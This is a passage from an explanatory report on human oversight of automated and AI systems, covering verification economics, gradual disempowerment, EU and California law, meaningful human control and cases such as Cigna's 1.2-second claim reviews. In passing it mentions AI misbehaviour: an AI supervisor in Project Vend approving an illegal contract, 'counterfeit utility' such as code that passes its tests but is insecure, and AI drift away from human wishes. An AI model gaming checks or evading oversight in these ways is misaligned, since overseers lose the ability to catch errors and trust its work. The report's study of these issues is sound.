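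The mistakes typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, long before there was a final answer. Wang and colleagues think a separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught many of them. Such a judge would choose cases for review without relying on the agent's stated confidence, but somebody would have to test how well it chooses.

A company can look for errors that its selection misses by also having people check a random sample of the cases the machine was confident about. If 0.5% of those cases are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, they will find only two or three in 1,000 checks, at a cost of $2,000.

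## Why competition removes people and what mandates achieve

A company that pays for a check doesn't always get all the benefit. If a lender's software wrongly rejects a sound applicant, the lender loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a house. The break-even rule includes both losses, but a company deciding whether to keep the check has a financial reason to count only its own.

### Who gains when a check disappears

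Suppose a check costs a company $2 a case and prevents an average loss of $2.50, of which $1.50 would fall on the company and $1 on outsiders. Dropping the check saves the company a net 50 cents a case but costs outsiders $1, so together they are 50 cents worse off.

Competition makes it hard for a company to keep paying for a human check on grounds of conscience. Suppose two companies each earn 40 cents a case after spending 50 cents on the check. If one stops checking, it can cut its price by 45 cents and still earn 45 cents a case. A rival that matches the price and keeps checking loses 5 cents a case, so its managers may have to give up the check even if they think it worthwhile.

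Competition also removes checks that protect nobody. The software company that let a third of its pull requests through without human review did not later reverse a larger share of its changes. Companies also bear some of the harm they cause, because customers leave, but this happens only if customers notice the harm fairly soon and can tell who was responsible.

### Two costs that move at different speeds

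*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The paper compares the cost of having a machine do each task with the cost of having a person verify the result.

In the simplest version of their model, tasks are ranked from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. The cost of automating task *i* is

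*c*ₐ(*i*) = *i* / *K*,

where *K* stands for computing power and the knowledge that machines can draw on. Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating every task. The cost of verifying the result is

*c*ₕ(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*,

where *w* is the wage, *t*(*i*) is the time before a mistake would show itself, and *S* is the stock of human experience. Some programming errors appear within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because the verifier is answerable for the result until then. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee how things will turn out.

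A company automates a task when the cost of automating it, *c*ₐ, is below the wage, and can afford to verify it when the cost of verification, *c*ₕ, is below a budget *B*. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

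In the Runaway Risk Zone, a company can save money by using the machine without checking its work, as long as somebody else bears most of the harm. Catalini and colleagues call the result "counterfeit utility", meaning work that meets every visible target but fails later. An example is code that passes all its tests but contains a security hole.

They estimate the amount of harmful machine work as

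*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of machine labour, *s* is the share that people verify, and *τ* measures how closely the machines' work matches what people want. Suppose *s* is 80% and *τ* is 90%. Then 2% of machine labour is harmful. If machine labour grows tenfold and people can still verify only the same amount as before, *s* falls to 8% and the harmful share rises to 9.2%. The total harm is 46 times as large, although the machines are no worse.

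### The junior posts that train future checkers

Junior staff usually learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, so a company that automates routine work also removes the training of its future checkers. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their model, experience changes at the rate

*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ − *dS*,

where *T*ₘ is the share of working time people spend on routine tasks, *T*ₛ is the share they spend on deliberate practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. Experience settles where gains and losses balance, at (*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ)/*d*.

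Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine tasks and 10% on practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 5. If automation cuts routine work to 10% of their time, experience eventually settles at 2. After ten years it is about 3.1, and a check costs 61% more than before at the same wage. To keep experience at 5, people would have to spend 40% of their time practising, which somebody would have to pay for.

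AI may shorten that practice. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the work, suggests that AI simulations could compress years of experience into months. According to the paper itself, however, a computer can also learn to do any task it can simulate perfectly, so simulation can train people only up to the edge of what is known.

Experienced staff have a related problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. Each time an expert corrects a machine, the correction can become training data that reduces the need for her. She gains little by refusing, since a competitor with similar knowledge can sell the same corrections.

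### What the theory assumes and what it proves

Catalini and colleagues prove four propositions, but they assume much of what they prove. Their result that machines with enough computing power can do every task for less than the human wage follows immediately from *c*ₐ = *i*/*K*, which assumes that every task can eventually be automated. They also assume that people do less routine work as machines improve. Given that, they prove that experience falls unless deliberate practice replaces the lost work, and that companies can then afford to verify no more of what machines do than before, and probably less.

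People can get better at checking work, although MIT Sloan's press release describes the time they need for it as "fixed by biology". According to the paper, better tools for inspecting machines can shorten the wait for evidence of a mistake, and practice can give people more experience. The paper argues that companies left to themselves won't invest enough in either.

The effect of lost experience also depends on wages. In an extension of their model, Catalini and colleagues let an expert's pay rise faster than her experience. If pay is proportional to experience to the power of 1.5, the fall in experience from 5 to 3.1 makes a check 21% cheaper, unless the shortage of experts pushes up their pay. So the model doesn't establish that losing experts always makes checking more expensive.

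Another weakness concerns the gap between what machines can do cheaply and what people can afford to verify, which the model uses to predict how far machines drift from human wishes. *τ* settles at

*T* / (*T* + *ηg*),

where *T* is the share of time people spend on oversight, *g* is the gap (or zero, if people can verify more than machines can do), and *η* is how strongly the gap causes drift. If *T* is 0.5 and *η* is 1, a gap of 0.1 gives 83% and a gap of 0.5 gives 50%.

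But the size of the gap can be misleading. Suppose machines can cheaply do 60 of 100 tasks and people can afford to verify 60, but only 30 tasks fall in both groups. The gap is zero and the formula predicts no drift, though half of the automated tasks go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked tasks are what matters, and expect the two measures to rise together when automation outpaces checking.

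They also warn against using AI to check AI, because similar systems may have the same blind spots. The supervising agent that approved the illegal onion contract in Project Vend is a good example. But the size of the penalty in the model is an assumption, and in Anthropic's experiment the AI classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. An AI checker can therefore be better than a person who barely looks, even if it shares some blind spots with the system it checks.

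The claims about markets are the least developed. Catalini and colleagues only sketch how companies underinvest in verification and how liability might change this, and leave the full treatment to a later version.

### Evidence on junior jobs and unchecked work

The best evidence they cite is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. An update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in August 2026 put the gap at 19% in the most exposed jobs. The original decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly supported workers. This fits the first half of the missing junior loop. It doesn't show that these occupations will have worse checkers in ten years, which nobody can know yet.

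Research on robotic surgery is more relevant to the training problem. Beane found that surgical robots left trainees with less to do in the operating theatre, and that those who learned the skills did so through unofficial practice. So people who lose routine work may find other ways to practise, but probably not all of them will.

People also appear to skip verification when nobody sees it. Catalini and colleagues cite Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce more and hide it from their managers. McClune (2026) reports in *AI's human in the loop means you* that OpenAI dismissed several contractors who had used AI for work meant to supply human judgement of OpenAI's models.

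The paper's examples of larger disasters are weaker evidence. It compares the danger to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, the failure of Zillow's automated house-buying business and the Texas power failures of 2021. These cases show that a system can look healthy until unusual conditions arrive, but the Texas grid failed mainly because it wasn't ready for cold weather.

Companies may also find that they have removed too many people. McClune reports that the research firm Gartner predicts employers will rehire 30% of the employees they replace with AI by 2029, unless they change how they plan their workforces. She adds that some companies already pay former senior staff higher rates as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Gartner's figure is a forecast and McClune's article is an opinion piece, but they raise a reasonable objection to the idea that competition only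 pushes companies to remove people. Rehiring helps only while experienced people are still available.

### Why being needed gives people influence

A wider version of the argument concerns people's power as citizens and consumers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want to buy because people have money, which most of them have because someone needs their work.

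Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to educate them, and one that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections. They point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can often ignore most people while keeping the army and the elite loyal.

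If AI does most of the work, governments could come to resemble rentier states. This could happen without any AI seizing power, because companies replace staff and governments automate their armies to keep up with rivals that do the same. Those that keep strict human oversight fall behind. Companies that profit can then spend the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more people.

People can keep formal oversight while losing influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which citizens vote and politicians sign the laws, but AI systems draft, explain and carry out those laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal authority from effective influence, and reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

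### Whether a required but needless person has influence

A government could respond by requiring companies to keep people in certain jobs. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposals, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a rule when it costs them more to follow. If only some countries adopt such rules, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

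Another problem with relying on required jobs is that the workers can stop production by going home only while the law exists, and repealing it would not reduce the company's output. Workers whom a company needs for production have this power with or without a law. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the state gains power over people who live on welfare payments funded by money it collects from AI companies.

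A person whose role is required by law may still matter if she can refuse to act. Kulveit and colleagues note that police officers, soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders. A law that required an officer to authorise every arrest would preserve that possibility, even if software chose the suspects more accurately. The officer would need to be truly free to refuse, and the government must not be able to replace her immediately. A petrol station attendant whose job is required by law benefits from his wage but gains no such power over anyone else.

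In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out most of politics. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit the strikes, protest movements and new parties that would probably appear long before people lost their influence. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička is right that conflict is likely. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that each attempt to use one institution to restrain another can weaken both. Neither side has evidence to settle which effect would be stronger.

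*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, offers a simpler reply. It expects people to keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and suggests taxing AI's profits to support those who lose their jobs. People can keep influence without being economically needed. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but are often politically powerful because they vote, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. But these cases don't show that influence would survive if almost nobody were needed, since pensioners live among working relatives and Norway still taxes its workers.

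Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore plausible as a warning but much weaker as a forecast. It suggests asking whether the person a mandate requires keeps knowledge or authority that would help people take back control.

### The EU's AI Act

Legal mandates differ widely in what they require of the person in the loop. The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed requirements, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants or rates people's credit.

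Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Taken literally, this rules out an untrained clerk who is only allowed to click "accept".

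These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Companies can prepare now, but there is no record yet of how well these two articles of the Act work.

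Article 14 has already drawn criticism. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, argues that it presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the overseer, who is supposed to monitor a complex system, detect its errors, interpret its output and know when to stop it. The experiments on approval and attention support that criticism, and being aware of automation bias does not cure it.

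McClune adds that workplaces tend to penalise the person who overrides the machine. She offers no data, but this could easily happen where a company counts every override as a delay. Reviewers there would have formal authority to override the machine but little freedom to use it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

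Companies could try to get around the article by having software produce a score and an employee make the nominal decision from it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

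The ruling makes it harder to gain legal protection by giving a person a nominal role. It doesn't require banks to have a person assess every applicant, and a bank that gives the score little weight isn't affected in the same way. People will dispute what "strongly" means, especially where an employee can overrule the score but hardly ever does.

Intervention on request is much cheaper than checking every case. If a lender rejects 10,000 people and a half-hour review costs $30, reviewing everyone costs $300,000. If only 2% ask for a review, the cost is $6,000. But the other 9,800 get no check at all, and the people who ask may not have the strongest cases. Some won't know they have the right to a review and others will assume the decision was correct, so part of the saving comes from errors that nobody contests.

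### Dismissals in California

California has tried to set a similar limit for employers. In 2025 its legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its notice requirements would also cover harmless tools. A 2026 measure again sought to stop AI from dismissing workers on its own.

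The duty to gather other information is the most useful part of the vetoed version, because a reviewer who sees only the AI's reasons will probably find them convincing. At Andon Market, people reviewed the AI manager's recommendation to dismiss an employee before they carried it out. That review would comply with a ban on decisions made by AI alone, but a rule requiring independent information would make the company show what the reviewers had looked at besides the AI's records, such as the employee's own account.

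### Rules that keep people in jobs

Some older mandates require a worker whether or not there is a decision to make. Supporters usually cite safety, and the mandates also protect jobs. Bans on self-service petrol are the simplest case. New Jersey has barred drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, officially because of fire and other hazards. When Oregon largely ended its ban in 2023, New Jersey became the only American state where drivers may not serve themselves.

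Economists comparing places with and without bans on self-service fuel have estimated that the bans raise prices by a few cents a gallon. At four cents, a driver who buys 500 gallons a year pays $20 more, and every billion gallons costs drivers $40 million. In return, attendants have jobs, and older or disabled drivers don't have to get out of the car. The cost rises with fuel use, so it is heavier for people with low incomes and long commutes. The safety argument is now weak, since drivers in other states have filled their own tanks for decades. Voters may still want the ban as a job programme, and $20 a year is too little for most of them to campaign against.

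The American train-crew rule has a better safety argument and less certain costs. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) required at least two crew members on most trains, with exceptions and a procedure for approving smaller crews. Supporters of such rules often cite the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Canada, when an oil train operated by one man rolled into the town after he had parked it and left it unattended, killing 47 people. A second person can check that the brakes are set, walk along a stopped train or help after a collision.

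When the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) first proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016, it conceded that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, but a court later overturned the withdrawal. Railways pay the second crew member's wage and can pass some of it on to the companies whose goods they carry. Automated metros give some idea of the possible savings from smaller crews, but metros run on closed lines with platforms, while a freight train may break down far from any road.

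American dockworkers got their protection by contract. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at ports on the East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. The agreement its members ratified in February 2025 runs until September 2030. It raises wages by 62% over six years, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, and allows some partly automated machines with job protections.

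Terminal operators bear the cost of the ban first, followed by shipping companies and eventually people who buy imported goods. How much they lose is unclear, because port automation has often disappointed. McKinsey reported in 2018 that automation had cut ports' operating costs by 15% to 35% but had also lowered productivity by 7% to 15%. The ban costs little where the machines work poorly, but it will cost more if they improve before 2030.

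The dockworkers' case also supports part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The workers could demand the clause, which secured their jobs for six years, because employers needed them in 2024 and a strike closed the ports. If the ports need fewer of them by 2030, they will have less to bargain with. A law lasts longer than a contract in principle, but its supporters need enough votes to keep it.

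### Green's criticism

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known case against mandatory oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found two problems. The policies expect people to correct an algorithm's errors, although research suggests people usually can't do this reliably. Because the policies appear to provide a safeguard, they also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, officials can blame the employee overseeing the algorithm instead of the agency that bought the system.

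The evidence on approval supports his first point, since a regulator that accepted permission prompts as a safeguard would probably be relying on people who miss most dangerous commands. The second point is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human oversight. It is still plausible, since promising human review costs much less than fixing an algorithm.

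Defenders of mandates can reasonably reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain a circumstance that the form had no box for, and a human reviewer can slow down a system that would otherwise reject thousands of people overnight. These are among the roles that Crootof and colleagues distinguish, and both have value even when reviewers catch few errors.

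A mandate also counters competitive pressure directly. If every lender in a country has to pay for the same $2 check, none of them can undercut the others by dropping it. This works less well against a foreign competitor or a company that complies in name only. A company that has to employ a reviewer will look for the cheapest one who satisfies the wording of the law, which may require only that somebody be present.

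Regulators can make the wording harder to satisfy, as the SCHUFA ruling did. According to Verfassungsblog, Schwemer and Koivisto want clearer legal definitions and evidence about where a person helps, perhaps with error rates as a benchmark. They don't want to abolish human involvement, but they warn against assuming that a decision is better because a human made it.

### Liability, insurance and proof

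One alternative is to make companies pay for the harm and let them decide whether to prevent it with people, software or a safer product. In the example at the start, the check costs $2 and prevents $2.50 of harm, so a company that bears at least 80% of the loss no longer gains by dropping it. Catalini and colleagues favour this approach. In their model, a company that pays for more of the damage sets a higher budget for verification, which moves some tasks out of the Runaway Risk Zone.

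Liability is weakest where the harm is spread across many people or appears late. Thousands of applicants who each lose a little won't all sue, and some will never find out why they were rejected. A small company may also cause more damage than it can pay for. Compulsory insurance helps with that problem, and an insurer can charge less to customers who check their systems properly. Insurers need data to set those prices, which is why Catalini and colleagues want standard incident reports and records of what AI agents did. They also expect the business to concentrate in a few firms large enough to carry the risk, which could leave customers with little choice.

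Green proposes instead to require proof in advance. A government agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports any human oversight it promises. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to automate, much as EASA expects manufacturers to show that one pilot is as safe as two.

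An agency could test its reviewers with planted errors and sound cases before it launches the system, and repeat the test later in case they become careless. That costs money and delays useful systems along with bad ones. Tests can also miss the unusual errors that matter most. For decisions that are irreversible or affect people who can't easily sue, the testing seems justified. For a system that sorts office email, liability and ordinary complaints are probably enough.

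A requirement for proof would also change what companies compete on. If the law sets a detection rate, companies have a reason to reach it as cheaply as they can, and the cheapest way may be a second machine with no person watching. Lawmakers who want a person there for another reason, such as giving people a hearing or protecting jobs, would have to write that reason into the law and choose a different test for it.

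## When a person's presence amounts to control

Meaningful human control is the best-known test of whether a person whose presence is required also has control over the system. Campaigners developed the idea for weapons that select targets automatically, and others have since applied it to cars, hospitals and offices.

### From weapons to civilian systems

In *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, McCoy, Burkell and colleagues (2019) trace the phrase "meaningful human control" back to at least 2001, when T. K. Adams wrote about the decline of human decision-making in war. Article 36, a British campaign group, made it a political demand in 2013, when it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group's paper for a UN meeting of experts the following year gave the example of a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes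 on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop, but Article 36 didn't accept this as control.

In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said that meaningful human control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance for timely judgement and intervention, and someone who is accountable. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) compares this with definitions from three other organisations and finds that all but one require a person to be able to intervene. States have not agreed on a definition. The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" and asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

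Civilian systems raise the same problem. Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*). McCoy and colleagues mention an Australian government system that often overestimated the debts of people with very irregular incomes, because its designers hadn't considered such people. A person with the authority to look into odd cases might have noticed the errors.

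### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the fullest philosophical account of human control. It starts from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see every reason to go out and help an injured stranger and still be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same two conditions to it.

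Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. If a certain reason should lead it to act, two things must hold in a wide range of circumstances:

- If the reason applied, the system would act.
- If the reason didn't apply, the system wouldn't act.

A good record doesn't prove that a system decides for the reasons its users intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photos had snow. It got the familiar photos right but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a lender's software could refuse people because they live in a poor district, when the lender means to refuse people who can't repay.

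The reasons don't have to be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules rather than a driver's personal reading of them. Engineers can also help a system meet the condition by simplifying its surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still meet it on a road with a separate cycle lane.

The weakness of tracking is that someone has to decide whose reasons count as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still be used to do wrong. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is clearly to blame.

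The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system knows what it can do and what effects it may have, and realises that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She doesn't have to be present when they occur. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink.

The same person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for judging its results. Suppose the engineers behind a hospital's scanning software know that it works badly on children, but think that judging the results is the doctors' job. The doctors accept that job but believe the software works on children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case, with programmers and commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap. Naming a responsible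 doctor wouldn't close the gap unless she also learned about the software's limits.

### Five questions about a role

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system, so they don't say whether a particular employee has any control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an individual, which they call causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three make a person morally responsible, and the fourth makes her effective as well. In practice they become the first four of these questions:

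- Power: can she change the outcome? A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
- Knowledge: does she know enough about the situation to tell when to act and what would help?
- Attention and judgement: can she stay alert, make up her own mind and act on it? Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars could be so dull that nobody could.
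- Motives: does she want to prevent harm, and does the job let her act on that?
- Time: can she do all this before the harm happens?

It is more useful to treat lack of time as a separate question from knowledge and power, because it needs a different remedy. A better display may help someone who doesn't understand the situation, but not someone who has half a second to respond. Sterz and colleagues instead treat lack of time as something that weakens knowledge and power.

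A person's control depends partly on their motives, which are easy to overlook. A personnel manager who has to hire the best candidates and also prevent unfair treatment may find that these duties conflict. If employees must write a report every time they overrule the machine, some will let a bad decision stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a more satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests.

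A person must meet all five conditions to be an effective overseer. Each condition is a matter of degree, though, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A stop button may give a factory worker enough power over a robot arm, but it would be little use to a pilot in mid-air.

The table applies the questions to the roles in their usual form and gives the one that most often decides the matter.

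| Role | Does the person have control? | Deciding question | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception handler | Over the cases she receives | Power | She can't act on a case that the system never sends her. |
| Approver | Little, if requests are frequent | Attention and judgement | Scrutiny falls as requests pile up. |
| Standby operator | Only if the process fails slowly or safely | Time | The damage may come before she has found the fault. |
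| Signatory | Not through the signature alone | Knowledge | She can sign without knowing anything about the case. |
| Manual worker | No | Power | She carries out a step that someone or something else has chosen. |

Whether a person has control can depend on how the work is arranged. A doctor who studies a scan before signing the report has knowledge that someone who only signs it lacks. But control doesn't guarantee a good result. The remote agent who let a Waymo car pass a school bus in Austin could have kept it waiting but gave the wrong answer.

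### Three hard cases

A person with a stop button can't use it sensibly without information about when to stop. Suppose a worker watches a machine that fills medicine bottles, and her screen shows only that it is running. One batch in 1,000 is faulty, a faulty batch costs $500,000 if it reaches customers, and stopping a batch costs $2,000. Letting a batch through loses $500 on average, so she has no good reason to stop any of them. If a sensor showed that one batch had a one in 50 chance of being faulty, the expected loss would be $10,000 and she should stop it.

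Information can also arrive too late. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and shells, and DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that pressing the button to authorise it is close to the limit of human reaction time. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, contrasts modern systems with the experience of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received false warnings of an American nuclear attack in 1983. By their account, he had 30 minutes to decide and understood the system well enough to judge that it was malfunctioning. The C-RAM operator has no time for such a judgement, so most of the control belongs to the engineers, who had time to decide in advance what the gun should treat as a threat.

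The third case is a veto that a reviewer never uses because the machine is rarely wrong. Suppose the machine makes one error in 10,000 cases and she reviews 5,000 cases a year. Even if she read every case carefully, she would have nothing to reject in about six years out of ten. Over ten years the machine would make about five errors on average, and the chance that it would make none is below 1%. A reviewer who has rejected nothing in ten years has therefore almost certainly missed an error, but a single year without rejections is little evidence either way. Her control depends on what she would do if the machine were wrong, which the company can test by planting an error.

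### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

*How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in March 2023, describes a much-quoted case from American health insurance. Cigna's software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one the company accepted as a reason for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal on medical grounds, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

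That adds up to about 100 hours of work. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each claim, they would have needed 10,000 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the cost would have risen from $15,000 to $1.5 million, or $5 per refusal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software did simple matching and was not AI, that it handled common, low-cost procedures, and that the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. But patients could get a bill for a test they had expected the insurer to pay for.

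The doctors had the power to refuse to sign, but they lacked the knowledge to judge the cases because they didn't look at the files. Their motives are also open to doubt, since their employer saved money on every claim it refused. Whether they lacked time is less clear. No physical deadline forced them to decide in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is mainly evidence that nobody was reading the files.

Whether the software tracked the relevant reason in this case also depends on whose reasons count. If the reason was to apply Cigna's list, the software may have tracked it perfectly. If it was to pay for whatever a patient medically needed, a list of diagnoses could easily miss something in the file. The people who wrote the list had far more control over the refusals than the doctors who signed them.

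Patients filed a class action against Cigna in California in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of it go ahead. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make any refusal on medical grounds, and to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. This deals with the missing knowledge more directly than requiring only a doctor's signature. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so regulators would need records of what reviewers opened and for how long.

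### The moral crumple zone

Cigna's patients sued the company, but often the blame falls on the person closest to the system, though they barely controlled it. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone".

DiNapoli applies the term to the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the collision mainly on complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, and charged the captain with homicide. US accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system made the crew's mistakes more likely. In the mode the crew was using, another station on the bridge could take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. Control moved to another station by accident, and the crew became confused in the minutes before the crash. According to a press report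 that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or installed the system faced any known consequences.

The operator of an Uber test car was in a similar position in March 2018, when the car killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona. The operator's job was to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake without touching either. Chiodo and colleagues use the official investigation to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

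| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The operator was looking down, allegedly at her phone. |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's software detected the woman, then misclassified her several times. |
| 1.5 seconds | The software first predicted a collision. |
| 0.2 seconds | The car gave the operator its first warning. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the wheel. |

Nobody had programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

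The operator deserved some of the blame, but she took far too much of it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. But they also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and its failure to supervise its operators. Punishing her did not fix the late warning or change a job that demanded constant attention while giving her almost nothing to do.

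Overseers may feel less responsible than outsiders think they are. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to a drone crash than people who had a meaningful choice. Their judgement seems fair. The finding also suggests that an overseer who can't change much may stop trying, which is a risk for the company.

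### Monitoring, one final choice or a conversation

Chiodo and colleagues want to prevent this kind of scapegoating by giving people more influence. Their three classes (trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction) differ mainly in how much power the person has.

A clerk who can only confirm or block a loan refusal proposed by a lender's software is doing trivial monitoring. If the software lets her choose among three loans of different sizes for the applicant, her choice is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the software might display a question about why the applicant's income fell last year, and when she answers that he was on parental leave, recalculate before displaying the next question.

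More influence also brings risks. When a person makes a single final choice, much depends on how clearly the machine presents its results, because nobody gets a second chance to notice a problem. A long exchange can tire people, and small biases can add up over many answers. It can also look like close supervision even if none of the answers makes much difference. A company could ask a string of pointless questions to satisfy the law, and Chiodo and colleagues concede that outsiders would find this hard to detect.

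They argue that European rules on "meaningful" or "effective" oversight should require that a person have at least some influence on the machine's work, and preferably a continuing exchange with it. That goes too far as a general rule. A person often needs only the power to stop the machine, as with the robot arm, and a continuing exchange takes more time. If the clerk answers five questions at 30 seconds each, a loan takes her two and a half minutes instead of perhaps ten seconds. The argument is stronger for decisions like loans, where the person affected may have circumstances that aren't in the software's data.

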